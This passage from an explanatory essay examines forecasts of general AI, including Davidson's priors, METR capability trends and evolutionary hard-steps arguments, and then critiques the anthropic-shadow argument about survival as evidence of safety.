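But perhaps no system could have succeeded with less compute than a human brain would use in two weeks, which Davidson puts at about 10^21 operations. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 300 times as much. If so, compute had grown by only two and a half factors of ten since success became possible, and Davidson expected another three to six by 2036. Most of the trials were still ahead, so the past failures were only weak evidence against success by 2036, and he put the chance of it between 13% and 22%. He calls the biological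 comparisons behind these figures highly speculative. His central estimate from all the compute methods was 15%.

### The forecast of 2021 and what has happened since

Davidson gave equal weight to years, research and compute, and gave 10% to the possibility that general AI can't be built. His central estimate was an 8% chance of general AI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He meant these estimates as a starting point for someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI but nothing about what the systems could do.

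Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if it had not arrived by 2025. Much of the fall comes from the shorter window, which is eleven years instead of sixteen.

Meanwhile, compute has grown faster than he assumed in his conservative scenario, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. The faster growth means that more trials have failed by now than the scenario implied, but it also makes his higher assumptions about future spending more plausible.

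The biggest change is in how far AI systems are from general AI, which the method leaves out. Davidson warned that the method's near-term figures were too high because the systems of 2020 were so far from general AI. That objection is now much weaker. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes programmers leaving AI agents to carry out substantial projects alone, and an OpenAI model disproving a well-known mathematical conjecture. He also reports that an index of about 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, though other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

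### Is research really a series of trials?

One objection is that there is no well-defined first trial. Nobody could have built general AI in 1957, because too many other things had to come first, so it makes little sense to ask how likely success was that year. Davidson accepts that the figures for the early years are unrealistic. He suggests that a forecaster can start the count later or treat general AI as several separate problems that researchers must all solve.

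Surprisingly, dividing the task into parts raises his estimate. If the chance of success within the first century stays at about 25%, the chance by 2036 is 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Having more parts makes success in the early decades less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

This result holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are left. If three unrelated problems are known to remain, and each has gone unsolved through 64 years of work, Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, but gives only a 0.8% chance that all three will be. With five problems, the chance falls to 0.03%. Someone who believes that general AI still needs several unrelated breakthroughs therefore has a much better argument for a late date than someone who relies only on the seventy years of failure. The assumption that the breakthroughs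 are unrelated is the weak part of this argument, since similar training methods have recently improved writing, programming and mathematics together.

Another objection is that the chance of success can't be constant in a field whose inputs keep growing. Counting research or compute instead of years partly answers the objection. Davidson also argues that the choice of inputs affects his results much more than the assumption of constant chances does. He expects that a different model with the same inputs would change the figure for 2036 by less than a factor of two, but admits that his argument isn't conclusive.

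An exception is a search with a known end, where each failure makes success on the next attempt more likely. If someone's keys are in one of ten drawers, the chance of finding them in the next drawer rises from 1 in 10 at first to 1 in 4 after six empty drawers. Davidson's method can't represent this because failures can only lower the chance of success in it.

Some people do think the search for general AI has an end point, and on their view the failures so far count for an earlier date. They expect general AI to arrive by the time developers use as much compute as the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors did over evolution, perhaps 10^41 operations. Davidson tried spreading 80% of the probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41. This gave a 15% chance of general AI by 2036 if spending on compute grew slowly and 29% if it grew quickly.

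### Seventy years of false alarms

Predictions of general AI have failed along with the attempts to build it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which fits the joke that general AI is always twenty years away. They reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts found in 2016 that this comparison was based on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it isn't evidence that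 experts know no more than anyone else.

A collection like this probably makes past opinion look more excited than it was. People who expect general AI soon have a reason to write about it and give a date, while those who don't expect it in their lifetimes may never mention it. Polling a whole group avoids some of this bias. In 1973 the British researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, most of whom thought machines with adult human intelligence were at least fifty years away. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 Open Philanthropy review of past AI forecasts, likewise concluded that people often exaggerate the early hype, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

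The record also looks bad for the simple reason that, until general AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong. This would be true in 2026 whether general AI was going to arrive in 2027 or 2227. The unbroken run of failures therefore provides no evidence about the arrival date beyond the fact that nobody has built general AI yet.

Because earlier predictions that general AI was near were wrong, a new one deserves less weight. Suppose experts would predict general AI within twenty years 90% of the time if it was that close, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The prediction would then be only 1.5 times as likely when general AI is near, and would raise a 20% probability that it is near to 27%. If experts always predicted general AI within twenty years, another such prediction would be no evidence at all. The prediction doesn't make a late date more likely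 in either case.

People have also predicted that AI advances would take longer than they did. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go, but it took nineteen. Wiblin notes that people have repeatedly predicted since 2022 that AI progress was about to stall, and it hasn't yet. He gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that it would take another decade to make AI agents work, but two months later was comparing them to a powerful alien tool.

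### Forecasts from measured ability

Davidson says his method is less useful when people can measure how much progress they have made and how fast they are making it. The best-known attempt to measure this for AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. According to Wiblin, this length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best systems could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks hard enough to measure them properly.

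Sixteen hours is within that range, and seven doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. That would take 28 months at the recent pace and 49 at the older one, so the trend would reach year-long tasks between late 2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also builds on METR's measurements. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

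Wiblin gives several reasons for caution. One is that METR compares AI systems with people who have never seen the software, and someone who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. Making up that difference would take a little over three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace. A success rate of 50% is also far too low to replace staff. By METR's rule of thumb, a system with a 50% success rate always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Reaching high reliability would take several more doublings.

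The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR mostly uses clearly specified tasks in software, security and machine learning. A computer can often check such work automatically, which makes it easy to measure but also lets developers train AI on it intensively, so AI improves at it quickly. This is the damaging kind of selection effect, because the tasks measured are the ones where progress is fastest. Nobody knows how far AI lags on work that is harder to check, such as running a business, where Wiblin finds that it still struggles.

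These measurements would have to be strong evidence to justify forecasting that general AI will arrive soon. Someone who starts from Davidson's 4.6% and now gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 must believe that recent progress was about 21 times more likely if general AI arrives by then than if it doesn't. They should also avoid counting the growth in compute twice, since Davidson's figure already includes some of it.

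The Forecasting Research Institute published more cautious forecasts in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it by 2047. For the experts, this implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

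The institute's definition partly explains the late dates. An AI system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

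## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that general AI is within reach?

The evolution of human intelligence shows that general AI is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that general AI is within reach. Human brains are physical objects that arose without a designer, so ordinary matter can produce general intelligence in at least one way. How soon engineers can find another way depends partly on how lucky evolution was on Earth, which people can't infer from their own existence alone.

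### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both used evolution to argue that people could build human-level AI this century. Moravec compared the task to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things can fly long before anyone built an aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into four steps:

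1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The dispute is mostly about whether intelligence was hard for evolution and whether engineers can do at least as well.

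There are good reasons to think that engineers can match what evolution did. They can plan, use theories and abandon a bad design, whereas natural selection works on random mutations and favours anything that helps an organism reproduce, such as a better immune system. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are fairly easy for modern people but hard for evolution. But this advantage may be larger for some problems than for others. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that confidence in AI researchers has to rest on evidence other than evolution, and that anyone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

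### Why one success says little

Shulman and Bostrom mainly object to inferring, from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence, that producing it was not extremely hard. They compare two hypotheses. On the easy one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. On the hard one, it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. Under both hypotheses, everyone who investigates will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because nobody lives on the planets where it didn't. Similarly, if David goes looking for centenarians, he will find ten of them whether or not their diet works.

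The same objection doesn't apply to most products of evolution. Bats and dolphins find their way by echolocation, but people could have evolved on a planet without it. If echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds in favor of the higher figure by 100. An engineer can therefore infer from bats that sonar isn't absurdly hard to develop, but can't infer the same about intelligence from the existence of humans.

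SSA and SIA lead to very different conclusions about the two hypotheses. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet whichever hypothesis is true, so this observation doesn't change the odds. This assumes the universe is large enough that intelligence would evolve somewhere even if the hard hypothesis were true. In a smaller universe, the hard hypothesis would probably mean there were no observers, so the existence of any observer would be strong evidence against it.

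SIA multiplies the odds in favor of the easy hypothesis by about 10^1000, because many more people would be in our position if that hypothesis were true. Someone who initially thought the hard hypothesis was a trillion trillion times more likely would still end up almost certain that it was false.

However, SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what we see, not those on which intelligence evolves most easily. We see a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, and no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would arise so late, and aliens might have settled Earth before humans appeared. Shulman and Bostrom add that advanced civilisations might run huge numbers of conscious simulations. A few civilisations could then create about as many observers as a great many could, so SIA would no longer strongly favour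 intelligence evolving in every solar system over it evolving much less often.

SIA almost settles the question before any evidence from evolutionary history is considered, whereas the answer under SSA depends on the details of that history. This is a reason to be wary of SIA here. Under the same rule, anyone who thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers like them exist must conclude that they certainly do. A forecaster who doubts SIA needs evidence that would have looked different if intelligence were hard to evolve.

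### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Some of the best evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop similar abilities. Human ancestors had to develop every ability that human intelligence requires, or nobody would be asking the question, but other lineages did not have to develop those abilities.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of humans and crows separated about 300 million years ago, and those of humans and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

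Suppose ten lineages descended from the wormlike ancestor could have developed complex cognition, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so. The human lineage must have succeeded for anyone to ask the question, but the chance that any of the other nine also succeeded would be only about 9 in a million. The existence of clever octopuses is therefore strong evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use doesn't take extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like Earth.

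This evidence doesn't cover everything the lineages share. Nervous systems like these appear to have evolved only once in Earth's history, so they could have been extremely hard to evolve. The common ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that later made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but they all use opsins, proteins the common ancestor already had. Crows and elephants may also share more recent luck, such as the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs.

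Convergent evolution also doesn't show that the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's is easy. No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is only weak evidence that the step is hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that another toolmaking species would need, so a civilisation might well be alone on its planet even if intelligence like its own evolves easily.

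Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the existence of clever animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system, there may be a hard step between animal and human intelligence, or the common ancestor may by luck have had an unusually good brain design to build on.

### Carter's hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, roughly half of the Sun's expected 10-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason why evolving intelligence should take about as long as a star burns. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, people should have appeared much earlier. Carter therefore thought that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than stars last, so it never appears on most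 planets, and observers live on the few where it evolved in time.

He suggested that evolution has to complete one or more hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the time available. Suppose there are n of them, which must happen in order within a window of length T. Once the previous step is complete, step i has a small constant chance r_i of happening per year. If each average wait, 1/r_i, is much longer than T, the chance of completing all the steps in time is approximately

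r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n × T^n/n!

The chance of completing all n steps within time T is proportional to T^n, as *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) also states. The formula works because each possible set of completion dates has nearly the same small probability, r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n, and T^n/n! measures how many sets fit into the window in the right order. All those sets are therefore about equally likely among planets that succeed, so on average each step takes T/(n + 1), however hard it is, and the same amount of time is left over at the end.

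For example, suppose that life has a window of 6 billion years and must complete two steps in order, with average waits of 100 billion and 1,000 billion years. The chance of completing both is about 0.06 × 0.006/2, or 0.018%. On the planets that succeed, each step takes about 2 billion years on average, which leaves about 2 billion years to spare. If the second step were a thousand times harder, successes would be a thousand times rarer, but each step would still take about 2 billion years on average on the planets that succeed.

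The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Anyone who hears only about the successes will find that a lock expected to take a million years to pick took about as long, on average, as one expected to take ten hours.

The even spacing holds only on average. In the two-step example, a given step takes less than 0.6 billion years on 19% of the successful planets, so one planet's dates are a weak test of the model.

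### How many hard steps, and when?

The time left for life on Earth after humans evolved limits how many hard steps there could plausibly have been. If a planet completes all n hard steps within a habitable window of length T, the chance that it does so by time t is (t/T)^n. Carter initially proposed only one or two hard steps, because with more of them intelligence would usually have appeared later in the Sun's life. But later climate models suggest that Earth will stop supporting complex life in 1 to 2 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. Humans therefore appeared relatively late in the window, which is consistent with more steps, and Carter himself considered a larger number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

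Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that, with 1.1 billion habitable years left and seven hard steps, only 21% of planets with intelligence would have produced it as early as Earth did. If four-fifths of the habitable window has passed, the figure is 0.8^7, or 0.21. With 20 hard steps it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about 2 in 10 billion. So evolution could have been extraordinarily lucky a few times, but the dates rule out hundreds of such strokes of luck.

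The dates also limit how many hard steps could be recent. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a LessWrong forum discussion, makes the stronger claim that apes became humans too quickly for the change to have been a hard step.

Which conclusion is right depends on when the step to human intelligence first became possible. With five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given step takes less than 6 million years is only about 0.5%. So if only apes could have taken the step, it was probably not hard. But if crows, elephants or their ancestors could have taken it too, it had been possible for hundreds of millions of years, and it is not surprising that it eventually happened in an ape. The more cautious limit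 of one hard step therefore seems safer.

Hard steps in the distant past may not matter for AI, even if they required extraordinary luck. As Shulman notes, engineers already have computers and don't need to reinvent multicellular life. He adds that if the hard steps came early, AI with the intelligence of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning of human-level AI. A hard step between apes and humans would weaken the evolutionary argument more, because engineers might have to replicate it.

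One kind of luck can't be detected from the timing of evolution. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* distinguishes hard steps from "try-once" steps, which succeed at the first opportunity or never. A try-once step makes success rarer without adding to the power of T, so it doesn't change when successful planets produce intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom give nervous systems as a possible example. The first kind to evolve might fill every niche and prevent better kinds from evolving. If only one planet in a billion started with a kind that could eventually support human intelligence, all observers would live on those planets and see nothing unusual in the dates. The intelligence of octopuses doesn't rule this out either, because octopuses and humans inherited their neurons from the same ancestor. The best evidence on this point now comes from engineering, where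 networks of simple artificial neurons have kept improving as developers have made them larger.

### Were the steps hard at all?

In 2021, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of major evolutionary transitions to estimate how hard those transitions were. A letter in the review magazine Inference quotes their conclusion that the expected transition times "likely exceed the lifetime of Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude."

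The dates alone can't be used to tell how many orders of magnitude longer than the planet's history an evolutionary step takes on average. A step with an average wait of 100 billion years and one with an average wait of 100 trillion years would look almost the same on a planet that completed both. The upper end of any estimate of the average wait therefore depends mainly on the analyst's prior.

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who reviewed the work in *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference, seems to accept that humans were unlikely to evolve on Earth by now. According to the letter, he rejects the conclusion that intelligent life is rare in the universe because he sees no good reason to think that the same transitions happen elsewhere. His objection matters for the search for aliens, but less for AI, where the question is how much luck intelligence on Earth required.

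Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge Carter's model more directly in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. Each appears to have happened only once, and they are roughly 0.8 billion years apart on average, much as Carter's model predicts. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for both observations.

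An event might look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. The parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis come from bacteria that the ancestors of plants absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing around 100 million years ago. Only three living species are known to descend from that event. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

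The first lineage to develop an ability might also have prevented others from doing so. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have outcompeted any newcomers, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. So an event that happened only once was not necessarily unlikely.

Mills and colleagues attribute the dates to changes in Earth's environment. The air contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently. If so, Earth has been suitable for humans for only about the last 9% of its history, and hard steps aren't needed to explain why humans arrived so late.

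This alternative would help the evolutionary argument for AI, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen, and that wait wasn't part of the search for a way to make an intelligent brain. But oxygen can't explain why humans took another 400 million years to appear. Mills and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't disproved the hard-steps model, and that the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely.

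The two explanations are compatible. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post responding to Mills and colleagues, argues that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps fits most of the main facts about life's history reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if delays took up some of the time. Earth may therefore have had a couple of hard steps and some long waits for the right conditions, and we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

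### Evolution as an upper bound on computation

Some forecasters use evolution to put an upper limit on how much computation general AI could require. If engineers had no better method, they could in principle simulate evolution until it produced intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems of the past billion years in a single year would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, could provide. A more efficient search would need less, but they couldn't tell whether it would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

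The best-known version of this bound comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system with an impact as great as the Industrial Revolution's, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, she calculated it by multiplying about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 creatures alive at any time and 10^4 operations per second for each creature. The result is 10^41 operations, which some people treat as the end point of the search for general AI.

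That figure covers only one planet, on which evolution succeeded. If evolution succeeds on one planet in N, a simulation would have to cover about N planets to produce one success on average, so there is no bound unless N is limited. In Hanson's median scenario, one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space. Using that rate would raise the bound from 10^41 to 10^61 operations, which is too high to be useful.

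Multiplying by N probably overstates the problem. Running one search for N times as long is much more useful than taking the best result of N separate searches, so a single longer search could make up for the luck with much less computation. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil, a forecaster, took this into account and put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which raises the bound to at most 10^47. He also argued that no correction is necessary if all the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, since that would be too quick for a hard step. But that argument again assumes that the wait for the step began only recently.

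Other uncertainties about the bound are at least as large as these six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. Cotra counted only the activity of neurons, not the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. One critic included every atom in living things and their surroundings, and got 10^60 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the energy available on Earth and the efficiency of living bodies to get an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure.

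The selection correction would also have made little difference to Cotra's forecast, because she gave the evolution anchor only 10% weight. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, reports that the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. A millionfold increase would take just under six years at that rate, and almost eleven at the factor of 3.6 that the review attributes to Cotra's assumptions. If growth continued, even a full correction would delay only the most pessimistic tenth of her forecast, and by about a decade.

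Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which the review considers no longer plausible, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year and they improved by about 200%. Her choice of anchors made little difference, since keeping only the one based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days would barely have changed her result.

Forecasts now depend mostly on measurements of what AI systems can do, which require no assumption about how often intelligence evolves. The selection effect still matters to people who expect current methods to stall and treat simulating evolution as a fallback. They can't assume that 10^41 operations would be enough, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, and a simulation of Earth's history might not produce it again.

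## Is survival weak evidence of safety because no one could have observed the opposite?

Survival is usually good evidence of safety, even for people who could not have observed the opposite. Several researchers have disagreed because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so all living people are bound to find that their ancestors survived. But they overlook that a safe world is more likely than a dangerous one to last until somebody looks at its record. The main exception is a danger that threatened almost every planet before observers appeared there. Even then, whether survival is good evidence depends on which rule one accepts for reasoning from one's own existence.

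### The case for the anthropic shadow

The argument drew attention because of worries about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people feared it might create a black hole or set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

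In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) thought this kind of reply gave a false sense of security. However often catastrophes destroy planets, observers will find themselves on a planet that has escaped so far. In their view, life's survival on Earth therefore doesn't seem to rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, even though a region would then have only about a 1 in 10^174,000 chance of lasting 4 billion years.

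Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, which this selection effect could not distort. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Using a model of planet formation, they concluded with 95% confidence that such catastrophes are more than 2.5 billion years apart on average. They did not apply this limit to disasters that only new technology makes possible.

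Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the argument its name and its best-known formula, which Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already published. Let P be the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. People can be alive at the end of the period either because there was no eruption, which has a chance of 1 − P, or because there was one and they survived it, which has a chance of PQ. The probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is therefore

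PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have come close to wiping out humanity. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening every million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. The formula gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, so they infer that people who judge the danger from their own past will underestimate it by that factor.

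The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply the argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. The argument matters much less for a collision with a passing black hole, because astronomers can estimate that risk by studying the rest of the galaxy, much as Wald relied on evidence from outside his sample.

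### Two effects that cancel out

Thomas accepts that survivors should expect a frequency of 1/11 when the true chance is 1/2. But this calculation starts from a known chance and works out what record survivors will probably find. Forecasters instead know the record and want to estimate the chance. They also need to consider how likely anyone was to survive.

Suppose Jack knows that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Jack finds that there was one eruption in the last 11 periods.

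Of the dangerous planets that survive 11 periods, 39% have had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the safer planets that survive, because most of those have had none. This difference favours the dangerous hypothesis by 3.9 to 1 and is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. However, 39% of the safer planets survive 11 periods, compared with 0.14% of the dangerous ones, so Jack's survival favours the safer hypothesis by 281 to 1. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives overall odds of 72 to 1 that the planet is one of the safer ones.

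Jack would have got the same answer by counting eruptions and ignoring his survival. The chance of one eruption in 11 periods is 38.6% if the rate is 1/11 and 0.54% if it is 1/2, which again gives 72 to 1. The two methods always agree, because the chance of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

[n!/(k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

Survival contributes only the last factor, Q^k, which does not depend on P, so it cancels out when Jack compares values of P. The value of P that makes his evidence most likely is k/n, the frequency he observed.

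Ćirković and colleagues derive the same formula later in their paper, when they extend their model to a series of disasters. They assume that all values of P and Q are equally probable at the start, so the expected value of P after k disasters in n periods is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule without any correction for survival. Their extended model therefore does not support the 5.5-fold correction.

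Thomas describes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect. A negative medical test can be strong evidence against a disease, but someone who was almost certain to have the disease may still be likely to have it after testing negative. Similarly, once Jack knows that he has survived, finding one eruption in 11 periods is evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, but his survival has already made that hypothesis very unlikely.

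The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Jack will then find no eruptions, and Thomas says Jack should be confident that P is close to zero, just as someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times should be confident that it rarely lands heads. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low in both cases, since P can't be negative. The rule of three deals with that problem without anthropic reasoning.

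### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object that Jack shouldn't count his survival as evidence, because he wouldn't have existed to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Thomas answers by comparing Jack with people to whom this objection doesn't apply.

In one case, Jacob flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. Whenever it does, there is a known chance that his dog will bark. The dog stays silent throughout. Silence is more likely if there are few heads, but Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Toby Crisford had used a similar example in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, in which a catastrophe might turn a planet's sky from blue to green. Once the inhabitants have counted the catastrophes, they can ignore the colour of the sky.

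In another case, Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies Earth's history. She would have been alive to discover a fatal eruption on Earth, so she can clearly treat the absence of one as evidence of safety. She should estimate the eruption rate the same way Jacob estimates the bias of his coin.

Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know, including the number of eruptions on Earth and the fact that they both exist. They can't share the knowledge that he is Jack and she is Jill. This difference could affect their estimates of the eruption rate only if being Jack rather than Jill were more likely at some rates than at others. But given what they both know, there is exactly one Jack and one Jill whatever the rate. Thomas concludes that they should reach the same estimate.

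This also answers the claim that Jack could be certain of the Earth's survival without evidence. Before learning who he was, he might have been Jill, and in that case the Earth might have been dead. His knowledge that it survived depends on knowing that he lives there.

### The firing squad

Philosophers had already argued about a similar case when discussing why the laws of physics allow life. In his book *Universes* (1989), John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing fifty marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The prisoner could tell himself that there is nothing to explain, because he would not be there to wonder if they had hit him. Leslie thought this was plainly unsatisfactory, and that the prisoner should suspect the marksmen had meant to miss.

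Suppose a marksman who is trying to hit the prisoner misses one time in ten. All fifty would then miss by accident once in 10^50 executions. Even if the prisoner had thought beforehand that the chance of a plot to spare him was one in a million, the odds after all fifty miss are about 10^44 to 1 in favor of a plot.

Elliott Sober defended the opposite view in an early-2000s essay on the argument that the universe had a designer. He held that a likelihood must account for how someone came to make an observation. If the prisoner observes anything after the shots, he is certain to observe that he is alive, whether or not the marksmen meant to miss. On this view, his survival gives him no evidence about their intentions, but it does give some to a bystander, who could have seen him die.

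Jill is in the bystander's position and Jack is in the prisoner's, so defending the anthropic shadow requires something like Sober's distinction between the two. Leslie's view seems more convincing. The centenarians' age gave David little evidence about their diet because he had sought out old people, but nobody sought out a surviving prisoner. It would also be odd if the prisoner and the bystander shared everything they had seen and still reached opposite conclusions about whether there was a plot.

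Crisford gives an example in which treating survival as uninformative could be fatal. Someone playing Russian roulette picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and a gun that fires once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and has to play again. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player picked, there would be no reason not to switch. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one turn with the dangerous gun.

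Jonas Moss, a commenter on Crisford's post, had argued that people must take their own existence as given because they can never observe their own non-existence. The roulette example changed his mind. He decided it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning from the past but as uncertain when choosing what to do next, although he remained uncomfortable treating non-existence as something one could have observed.

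Unlike the roulette player, who can plan before the first shot, nobody alive today could have planned before the Earth's early history. That case therefore needs a calculation that doesn't depend on anyone having planned. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, another post against the anthropic shadow, raised a similar doubt about applying this kind of argument to the Cold War.

### The Cold War

People sometimes say that the absence of a nuclear war proves nothing, because anyone discussing it must live in a world that survived. Jessica Taylor tested this claim in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*. In her model, the universe has only one inhabited planet, and there is a 50% chance that a cold war happens on it. The risk that a cold war would cause extinction is either 99% or 10%, with both equally likely. One billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live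 afterwards unless humanity has gone extinct.

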